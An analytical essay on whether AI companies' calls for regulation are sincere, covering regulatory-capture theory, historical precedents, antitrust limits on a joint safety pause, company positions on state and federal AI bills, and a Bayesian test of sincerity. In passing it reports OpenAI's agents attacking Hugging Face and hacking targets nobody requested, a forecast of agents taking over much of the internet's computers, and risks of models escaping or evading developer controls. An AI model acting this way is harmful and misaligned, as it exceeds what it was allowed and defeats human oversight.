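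A third benefit is trust, since people may be more willing to use a product that an independent regulator has checked, just as patients take approved drugs they could not test themselves. Erickson cites a CNBC report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI as a risk to investors, so public distrust is also a financial problem. Amodei says the industry has "a crisis of trust" that advertising cannot fix, though his main remedy is for companies to deliver benefits such as cures for disease. Developers also share a reputation, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island, so even a careful developer has reason to want rules for the others.

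### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how groups with different motives produce laws. In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to help them do it, without the two groups ever having to meet.

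Yandle was especially interested in the form such laws take. Bootleggers and Baptists could both support closing liquor stores on Sundays, but only the Baptists would have wanted the police to spend the day looking for bootleggers. An AI safety campaigner and a leading developer might likewise agree on compulsory audits but disagree about strict liability or a ban on training larger models.

Critics of Anthropic think that people with a financial interest in the company are funding those who call for regulation on safety grounds. Erickson points out that Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, funds groups that campaign for AI regulation, and Sacks says the testing organization METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Such ties are a good reason to want a more independent evaluator. They are weaker evidence that the safety concern is a cover for seeking profit, because Tallinn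 had helped found two organizations concerned with AI risk by 2014, seven years before Anthropic began.

### Airlines, cigarettes and the ozone layer

American airlines are a clear case of an industry that sought protection from competition. Erickson says they took control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, but their trade association had also lobbied for the 1938 law that created it, complaining of destructive competition. The law gave existing airlines a right to keep their routes. From 1950 to 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service and granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged roughly half as much for trips of similar length. Most large airlines fought deregulation in the 1970s, although United, the largest, supported it. Protection did not make the airlines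 especially profitable, because they could not compete on price and spent much of the money from higher fares on extra flights with empty seats.

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States when it began supporting regulation by the Food and Drug Administration around 2000. Its main rivals opposed the law that Congress passed in 2009, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The critics could reasonably argue that the law favored Philip Morris. It restricted advertising, which a smaller brand needs more than a famous one does, and it required the agency's permission for new products but let cigarettes on sale in February 2007 stay on the market.

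Internal documents make Philip Morris's motives unusually clear. The public health researchers Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found in 2005 that the company was trying to repair a bad image that was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. It also hoped that regulation would improve its position in lawsuits. It got only some of what it wanted. Ten years after the 2009 law passed, it still had about half the market, but Congress had expressly preserved smokers' right to sue under state product liability law. Major health groups had also supported the law. The share of adults who smoked fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to under 12 percent in 2021, though smoking had been declining for decades and the law may account for only a little of the drop.

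DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight, the company spent years opposing restrictions. In 1986 it supported an international limit, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production in half. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. About three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

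The timing suggests that the science mattered. DuPont also had commercial reasons, as the business scholars James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997. An environmental group's lawsuit threatened to impose strict rules on American producers alone, whereas a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. DuPont was developing substitutes, but few customers would pay more for them while CFCs were legal and cheap. The treaty worked, whatever DuPont's motives were. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

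These cases suggest that the content of a law matters more than its supporters' motives. The airline law let a regulator decide who could compete, which is the power Stigler expected an industry to want most. The tobacco law and the ozone treaty each limited a harmful product, so the public could benefit even if the largest producer did too.

### A safety pact or a cartel

If Congress does not act, the labs could agree among themselves to slow down, with penalties for breaking the agreement. In the two-lab model, this contract would work as well as a law. But the same table of scores could describe two companies fixing prices. Each would do better if both kept prices high, and each would be tempted to undercut the other. The table counts only what the labs get, so it does not show whether their restraint protects the public or makes customers pay more for worse products.

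Such agreements risk violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law that prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, so courts consider no justification for them. These usually include agreements between competitors to limit output, and Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like one. The antitrust risk depends on what binds the labs to the pause.

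| Arrangement | What makes a lab pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Its own judgment, or public pressure | Low, because the labs have agreed to nothing |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | A failed safety test, its own or another lab's | Uncertain, because one lab's failure still holds back another's product |
| An agreement between labs | Its promise to competitors | High, because a court could call it an output limit |
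| A statute | The law | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Labs that want a credible pause must notify one another, check for cheating and punish it. These steps would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an illegal agreement.

Courts might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought the product. Still, few companies would want to spend years in court testing this and risk paying triple damages.

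Courts and regulators have reason to be wary of pacts that companies present as public-spirited. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

The dispute over AI began on September 12, 2026, when Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products.

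*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat the companies' request for a waiver as a sign that they knew they were taking a legal risk. The request alone is not very persuasive evidence of this, since a careful company would also ask before acting. Going ahead without a waiver looks worse, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to hold back, rather than just praising one another's essays.

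Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

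Ferguson's concern about the combination makes economic sense. Newcomers often break up cartels, so an antitrust exemption would be more dangerous alongside rules that kept them out. But companies would have less need for an exemption if the law were good enough. If Congress required labs to stop at defined danger thresholds, they could all stop without making an agreement with each other. Competitors are also generally allowed to lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has generally exempted joint appeals to government from antitrust liability, even when the aim is to hurt a rival.

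Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, and it answers in a *business review letter*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than one would assume from the debate over an exemption.

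A plan for labs to pause together would be easier to defend if a specific danger triggered the pause, the pause covered only models with that danger, and an outside body decided when it ended. Labs could use that body to share what they had learned about the danger, while keeping prices, customers and release dates out of the discussion. If they instead agreed to release fewer models until they felt ready, a regulator would have little way to tell their agreement from a cartel.

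## What AI companies have asked for and how they acted on real bills

A company can support regulation in general and still oppose every bill that would regulate it. Its letters to legislators are therefore better evidence than its executives' speeches of which rules it will accept. Some bills are badly written, however, and a company may have good reasons to oppose one.

### Licenses in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

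On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety standards, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. He said the burden should fall on companies like OpenAI and Google, not on small developers or open-source projects. Microsoft proposed licenses for highly capable models later that month. Google preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields.

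In September 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI sent European officials a paper opposing wording that could have put general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 model in the "high-risk" category, which carries strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. *TIME* published the paper that June. The text that the European Parliament approved the same month gave developers of such models some duties but did not treat the models as inherently high-risk.

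These positions do not flatly contradict each other. A license for models above some level of capability might not have covered GPT-3, and it is reasonable to regulate hiring software more strictly than the general model it runs on. But OpenAI asked for strict rules where nobody had drafted any, and for lighter ones where a draft existed. It was more cooperative in July 2025, when it signed the code of practice under the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

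Dario Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He compared the models of the near future to cars and airplanes, and said new models should have to pass safety tests, some run by outsiders, before release. He also warned that the science of testing was at an early stage and asked the government to fund it.

### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and, from 2026, required a yearly outside audit.

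Anthropic told legislators on July 23, 2024, that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm occurred, when the state would have to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. Anthropic wanted each company to write its own safety plan and face liability if a catastrophe followed. The quality of the plan would help determine whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to narrow the protection for whistleblowers.

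In August, legislators removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this. The amendments had removed much of what most resembled Altman's 2023 proposal for a public body that could act before a disaster. Anthropic's approval was lukewarm, but most of its competitors gave the bill less support.

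OpenAI opposed the amended bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21 that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and that OpenAI had not criticized any of its provisions. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote of Altman's support for regulation: "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

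There are good arguments for regulating matters of national security at the federal level. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so OpenAI's position meant having no binding rules for the time being.

Meta and Google also objected. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, since they could be responsible for how others used them. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said the decision was tough but California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

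### Disclosure laws in three states

California's next attempt, SB 53, required much less of developers. It kept the published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections but dropped the outside audits and the shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on one.

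In August 2025 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared companies duplicate paperwork and let them satisfy a state law by signing a voluntary agreement. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step toward harmony with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

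New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that it was too broad and that its fines, which could exceed $10 million, might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that cut the fines and brought it closer to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI then said they supported it, but asked for a federal law. Yet a super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was already campaigning against Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the act and was now running for Congress.

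Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass all three state laws, including Illinois's SB 315. His summary leaves out Clark's objections to the earlier version of RAISE. A company can oppose a draft and support the law that replaces it without contradicting itself, but Anthropic supported RAISE after it had become milder.

Supporting these laws required little change from the leading developers, because they already published safety frameworks. The Illinois law is a better test of their sincerity, since its audit requirement goes beyond what companies had been doing.

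### Attempts to bar state laws

In March 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI policy. OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. It counted 781 state bills and said they could slow American companies in their competition with China. Google also asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, to avoid conflicting laws.

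In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt such a freeze. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, warned publicly that a lack of regulation would hold the field back.

Amodei opposed the freeze in *The New York Times* that June. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he argued ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly and could leave nobody overseeing it. He asked the White House and Congress to create a national transparency standard instead. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Later that year, supporters failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order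 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Altman had changed his position by then. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies could release powerful AI, citing America's lead in the technology. The license he had proposed two years earlier would have been a form of approval. He also said it would be very hard to comply with 50 different sets of state rules. That is an argument for a single federal law, but it doesn't explain why the federal law should no longer include a license.

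The table gives each company's position on these measures, with its date and stated reason.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Barring state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2024: support if amended, because early enforcement was too prescriptive. August 2024: benefits likely outweigh costs | September 2025: for, because AI will not wait for Washington | June 2025: critical, as too broad. December 2025: for the amended act, as a basis for federal law | Early 2026: for, to make risks more visible | June 2025: against, because ten years is too long |
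| OpenAI | August 2024: against, because frontier AI is a federal matter | August 2025: wanted other agreements to count as compliance, to avoid duplication | December 2025: for the amended act, alongside a federal law | | March 2025: for, because state laws could slow the US against China |
| Google | Mid-2024: against, because it would harm AI development in California | | | | March 2025: for, to avoid a patchwork |
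| Meta | June 2024: against, because it would discourage open models | September 2025, after signing: a step toward balanced regulation | | | June 2025: for, according to the *Financial Times* |
| Microsoft | | | | | June 2025: for, according to the *Financial Times* |
| xAI | August 2024: for (Musk), because risky products need regulation | | | | |

An empty cell means only that no clear public position is documented. The company may still have taken a side, for example by opposing the bill through a trade association.

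### Anthropic moves from disclosure to binding rules

Semafor reported that in January 2026 Amodei was still asking mainly for transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China. By June he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had therefore supported disclosure first, to gather evidence for stricter laws later. He now thought that evidence existed, chiefly from Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at cyberattacks showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

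This explains fairly well why a company that wanted SB 1047's early enforcement narrowed in 2024 would ask for stronger enforcement two years later. It fits his July 2023 testimony less well, because he told senators then that models should have to pass tests before release. His requests became more modest while California was considering a bill, and then grew again.

In June 2026, OpenAI also asked for compulsory testing of frontier models before release, to be done by a federal body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a company could release its model anyway if the center missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on the center having enough staff to finish its tests on time. The plan was stricter than what Altman had wanted in 2025 but weaker than the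 license he had proposed in 2023.

### The September appeals

On September 12, Amodei went further and argued that companies had to slow down. He asked governments to do three things:

- Require every frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic was promising to do.
- Help companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, since some forms of coordination raise legal problems.
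- Seek coordination with China and other authoritarian governments, while keeping export controls in place.

Only the request about evaluators came close to a provision Congress could vote on. The other two described negotiations whose outcome nobody could specify in advance.

When others proposed a slowdown in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. He thought studying that period's models to prevent deception by later ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Two developments changed his mind. Since roughly that summer, AI had been helping to build its successors, and progress had sped up sharply. OpenAI's models had also attacked Hugging Face, with many AI agents working together to hack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents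 could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

Amodei's reasons are specific enough for others to examine, while Altman offered nothing as specific when he changed his position in 2025. The incident is documented, but the forecast of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own judgment.

VandeHei and Allen report that Altman agreed with Amodei's essay within hours and that Musk and Demis Hassabis backed its general direction. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) reports that Altman told *Fortune* that companies should put egos and competition aside and suggested that a joint plan might come soon. Later that month, Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for shared international standards on frontier AI. None of these statements committed a company to supporting a particular bill.

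### What Anthropic asked of Congress in November

Amodei's essay of November 30 came much closer to legislation. Amodei called it an early outline of a law and based it on five principles, which Parekh describes in more detail:

1. *Risk assessment.* A developer would assess each frontier model when it starts training or using the model internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
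2. *Testing and auditing.* A government agency, or outside organizations that it licenses, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run, following a defined procedure.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders would work inside each company and check that its safety practices operate as described, much as examiners do at large banks.
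4. *A speed limit.* A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable.
5. *Pacing.* A qualified agency would stop models that reach certain levels of capability without safety and security to match.

In September, Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies could use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds based on capability because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap would only slow it down. Parekh, who writes for investors, notes that a cap would also have cut demand for AI chips, which thresholds would not do directly.

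Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a license to train a model. Such a requirement would be stronger than the enforcement powers Anthropic asked California to narrow in 2024, and it resembles what Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. SB 1047 would have let the state act against a company with poor precautions, while under the new plan an agency could stop training even without an imminent danger.

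Anthropic's position on state laws also changed within six months. Its June framework said federal preemption should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters outside the safety functions that the federal law covered. According to The Decoder, Anthropic would let Congress override state laws only with a federal system at least as strict. By November, Amodei wanted a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. California could have lost its own frontier safety rules under the June version if Congress passed equally strict ones, but under the November version it could generally keep them and add more. Amodei cited the urgency of the situation as his reason. He also opposed any weakening of companies' existing liability in the same passage, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at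 length.

Amodei also supports three bills on chip exports: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. They are already written, so Congress could enact them sooner than anything in his outline. But they would mainly restrict Chinese developers and their suppliers, and would not require Anthropic to test or delay a model.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft asked for

Altman and Brockman published their own appeal a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether researchers could still monitor what a model was doing. Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that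 they also wanted standards to apply equally to every lab, leave room for different technical approaches and limit opportunities for misuse.

OpenAI gave its own experience as a reason for the proposal. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other companies followed comparable standards. Shared rules would keep a cautious company from falling behind, but OpenAI did not ask Congress for a law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

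OpenAI did suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it a one-in-four chance scores 4. Perplexity is easy to calculate and gives a single number, which is useful in a rule. But the score depends on the text the testers choose, and further training can make a model better at hacking or using tools without making it better at predicting text. A law based on perplexity alone could therefore miss the abilities it was meant to control. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests and has begun to publish its own scores.

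Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that people must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told *The Axios Show* that there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither statement contains a rule that a legislature could adopt, though Hassabis had earlier proposed an industry-funded standards body.

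The requests differ greatly in how much work they would leave to Congress.

| Request | What the proposal supplies | What Congress would have to settle | Close to a bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments (Amodei) | When to assess, and that internal models count | Which models, and what an adequate assessment contains | Yes, since state laws offer a starting point |
| Testing, with power to block (Amodei) | Four kinds of risk and a formal procedure | The agency, its budget and how much risk is too much | Mostly, given Anthropic's June framework |
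| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Employee-like access and a model from banking | Who appoints and pays them, and what they may publish | Mostly |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | 60 to 90 days | What counts as using a model to improve another | Yes, if it can define that use |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | The principle, and an agency to apply it | The thresholds and the matching safeguards | No, unless it leaves them to an agency |
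| Limits relative to people (Altman and Brockman) | A possible measure and a basis for the first threshold | The first limit, the checker and the penalty | No |
| Human control of AI (Hassabis) | One principle | Nearly everything | No |
| Regulation (Suleyman) | Support for regulation | Everything | No |

The length of the waiting period is easy to write into law, but its effect can depend heavily on how the law defines the uses it forbids. If an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug in software that the company also uses for training, the company might call this ordinary maintenance, although it speeds up work on the next model. A strict definition would forbid much everyday programming for two or three months, while a loose one would still allow the most valuable uses.

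### The response in Washington

Trump dismissed the September calls to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance urged caution, and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Democrats wanted a stronger response. House members met privately to discuss the subject, and Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a briefing with experts.

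The division was not entirely partisan. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, was due to speak at the same AI conference as Sanders. Members of both parties said they wanted more safeguards, but many doubted that Congress could agree on any. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, with little result.

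Two weeks after calling the appeals a conspiracy, Trump hosted the companies at the White House on September 29 to sign a voluntary accord. The same day, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The administration acted at least partly on one of Amodei's requests. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with encouraging further cooperation.

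The draft Great American AI Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require outside audits of frontier developers, which Brookings calls the baseline for responsible development. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had put forward a framework for frontier AI by early October. Londono (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help consumers and companies only if it replaced the various state laws.

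The disagreement over state laws could be harder to settle than the one over audits. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress to lead because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Amodei also wants Congress to act, but would let states go further. Companies that want relief from state rules have less reason to support a bill on Amodei's terms, while Londono's terms would appeal less to legislators who want to protect those rules.

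On December 2, after the November appeals, VandeHei and Allen noted that there had been no new statutes or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Sacks rejected the new plan as regulatory capture. The next day, as the White House and the companies set deadlines for the voluntary accord, *The Washington Sun* reported that Congress was still considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill.

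Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, according to Parekh, and some senators want a special committee on AI. But Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Londono expects that the threat of a veto could push legislators toward a lighter law than many of them want (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

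## How to judge whether a call for regulation is sincere

Anthropic and OpenAI have each supported some regulation and resisted some, so both their defenders and their critics can find evidence in the record. The two sides also disagree about what *sincere* means. A call for regulation is sincere if the speaker believes the stated reason for the rule and would still want the rule if it brought no private gain. Private gain means profit, market share, legal protection or prestige, but not being safer along with everyone else.

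A call for regulation can be sincere even if the caller expects to profit from it, as long as the stated reason alone would have been enough for them to support it. Suppose an executive thinks AI could help someone build a biological weapon, but backs a licensing law only because it would keep out startups. That call is not sincere, even though the executive believes the stated reason.

Consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for sincerity. An honest person can change their mind because of new evidence, and a trade association can cynically ask for the same tariff for fifty years. A sincere company has to want the rule even if it gains nothing from it, but it doesn't have to be so altruistic that it would accept a rule that left it worse off, and the rule it sincerely wants may still be a bad one.

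The definition fits a person better than a company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought researchers could learn to control the most advanced models, while others wanted their companies to stop training new ones. Employees who fear a catastrophe, investors who want a return and lobbyists who want a bill that can pass may support the same position for different reasons.

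People within a company may also want different things. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said in early December that he had not read a draft law his staff had written for congressional offices, and that the team had gone beyond its task. If so, Anthropic may not have had a single aim for that draft. It is easier to ask what particular people believe and what the company does.

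### What to look for

Outsiders can't observe whether a company would still want a rule that brought it no gain, so they have to infer this from its behavior. An action is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company is more likely to take it than a strategic one, which wants the rule only for its own gain.

The most familiar test is whether a company gives up money or time for its stated beliefs. A company that does is more credible than one that only talks, provided its rivals don't bear most of the burden. Specific proposals help because critics can later hold the company to a named threshold, agency or penalty. Timing matters too, since a company risks little by supporting a bill that has no chance of passing.

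Outsiders can also compare a company's speeches with what its lobbyists request in private, and check whether it accepts enforcement by others, including lawsuits from people it harms. A company that wants rules but no penalties may mostly want to appear regulated.

Any of these tests can mislead. A rich company can afford a sacrifice that improves its reputation, and a company that sincerely wants regulation may oppose a bill because it is badly written.

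### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why some of this behavior deserves much more weight than the rest. Suppose there are 100 sincere companies and 100 strategic ones, and that 90 percent of the sincere companies and 70 percent of the strategic ones make a general appeal for regulation. Of the 160 companies that do so, 90 are sincere, so hearing the appeal raises the probability that a company is sincere only from 50 to 56 percent.

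Suppose 60 of 100 sincere companies and 15 of 100 strategic ones back a specific bill that would cost them money. Of the 75 companies that back it, 60 are sincere, so this evidence alone would raise the estimated chance that a company is sincere from 50 to 80 percent. Of the 125 that do not, 40 are sincere, so not backing the bill would lower the estimate to 32 percent.

To combine the two, multiply the odds by the ratio for each piece of evidence:

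odds of sincerity = 1 × (90 ÷ 70) × (60 ÷ 15) ≈ 5.1 to 1, or about 84 percent

All these inputs are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without already knowing which companies are sincere. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argues that skepticism is warranted whenever the head of an established firm calls for more regulation. Someone who therefore starts with a 20 percent chance that a company is sincere would reach only 50 percent after seeing it back the costly bill.

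The multiplication also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that within each group, strategic or sincere, companies that make the appeal are no more likely than the others to back the bill. That assumption may fail, because a single publicity plan can produce both the appeal and the support for the bill. It is even less plausible for repeated appeals. Treating each of ten speeches as new evidence would push the estimate above 90 percent, but a strategic company that gained from its first speech would readily give nine more.

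### Anthropic, OpenAI and the others

Anthropic and OpenAI have the longest records to test.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Delayed training by six weeks and paused new releases, while leading the race | Paused some training, after its own models had attacked another company |
| Specificity | High, with a detailed framework in June and an outline of a law in November | Mixed, with compulsory testing in June but no figures in November |
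| Support when passage was likely | Endorsed SB 53; gave SB 1047 lukewarm approval after legislators narrowed it | Opposed SB 1047; supported RAISE once the governor had softened it |
| Public and private agreement | Doubtful, because of a leaked draft bill | Doubtful, because it lobbied for lighter European rules and its president helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of RAISE |
| Enforcement and liability | Now wants an agency able to block models, and opposes weakening liability | Wanted testing without giving evaluators a veto; named no penalties in November |

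Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, but answers that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Amodei could be sincerely worried and still sell shares, because he thinks a leading company has more influence over how others behave. But almost any commercial success can count as a contribution to safety under that theory, so the sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than the theory is.

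Anthropic's draft bill is unusually valuable evidence because outsiders seldom see what lobbyists give legislators. Politico obtained it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

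The draft would also have overridden some state laws, broadly in line with Anthropic's June framework. Its high threshold for blocking a model is harder to reconcile with Amodei's public warnings. A model that could teach a novice to make a pathogen might pose no imminent risk on the day of its release, because nobody had yet tried to use it that way.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He thought the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language because policymakers had asked to see it. He said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because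 Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft need not contain a company's ideal law, but considered it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering these terms in September.

Cimino has a point, because the June framework had already suggested limits on the agency's power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after the backlash, and Amodei's November outline was much stricter. Anthropic may have been correcting a staff mistake or limiting the damage to its reputation. The next text its lobbyists give to Congress will be better evidence of its sincerity than another essay.

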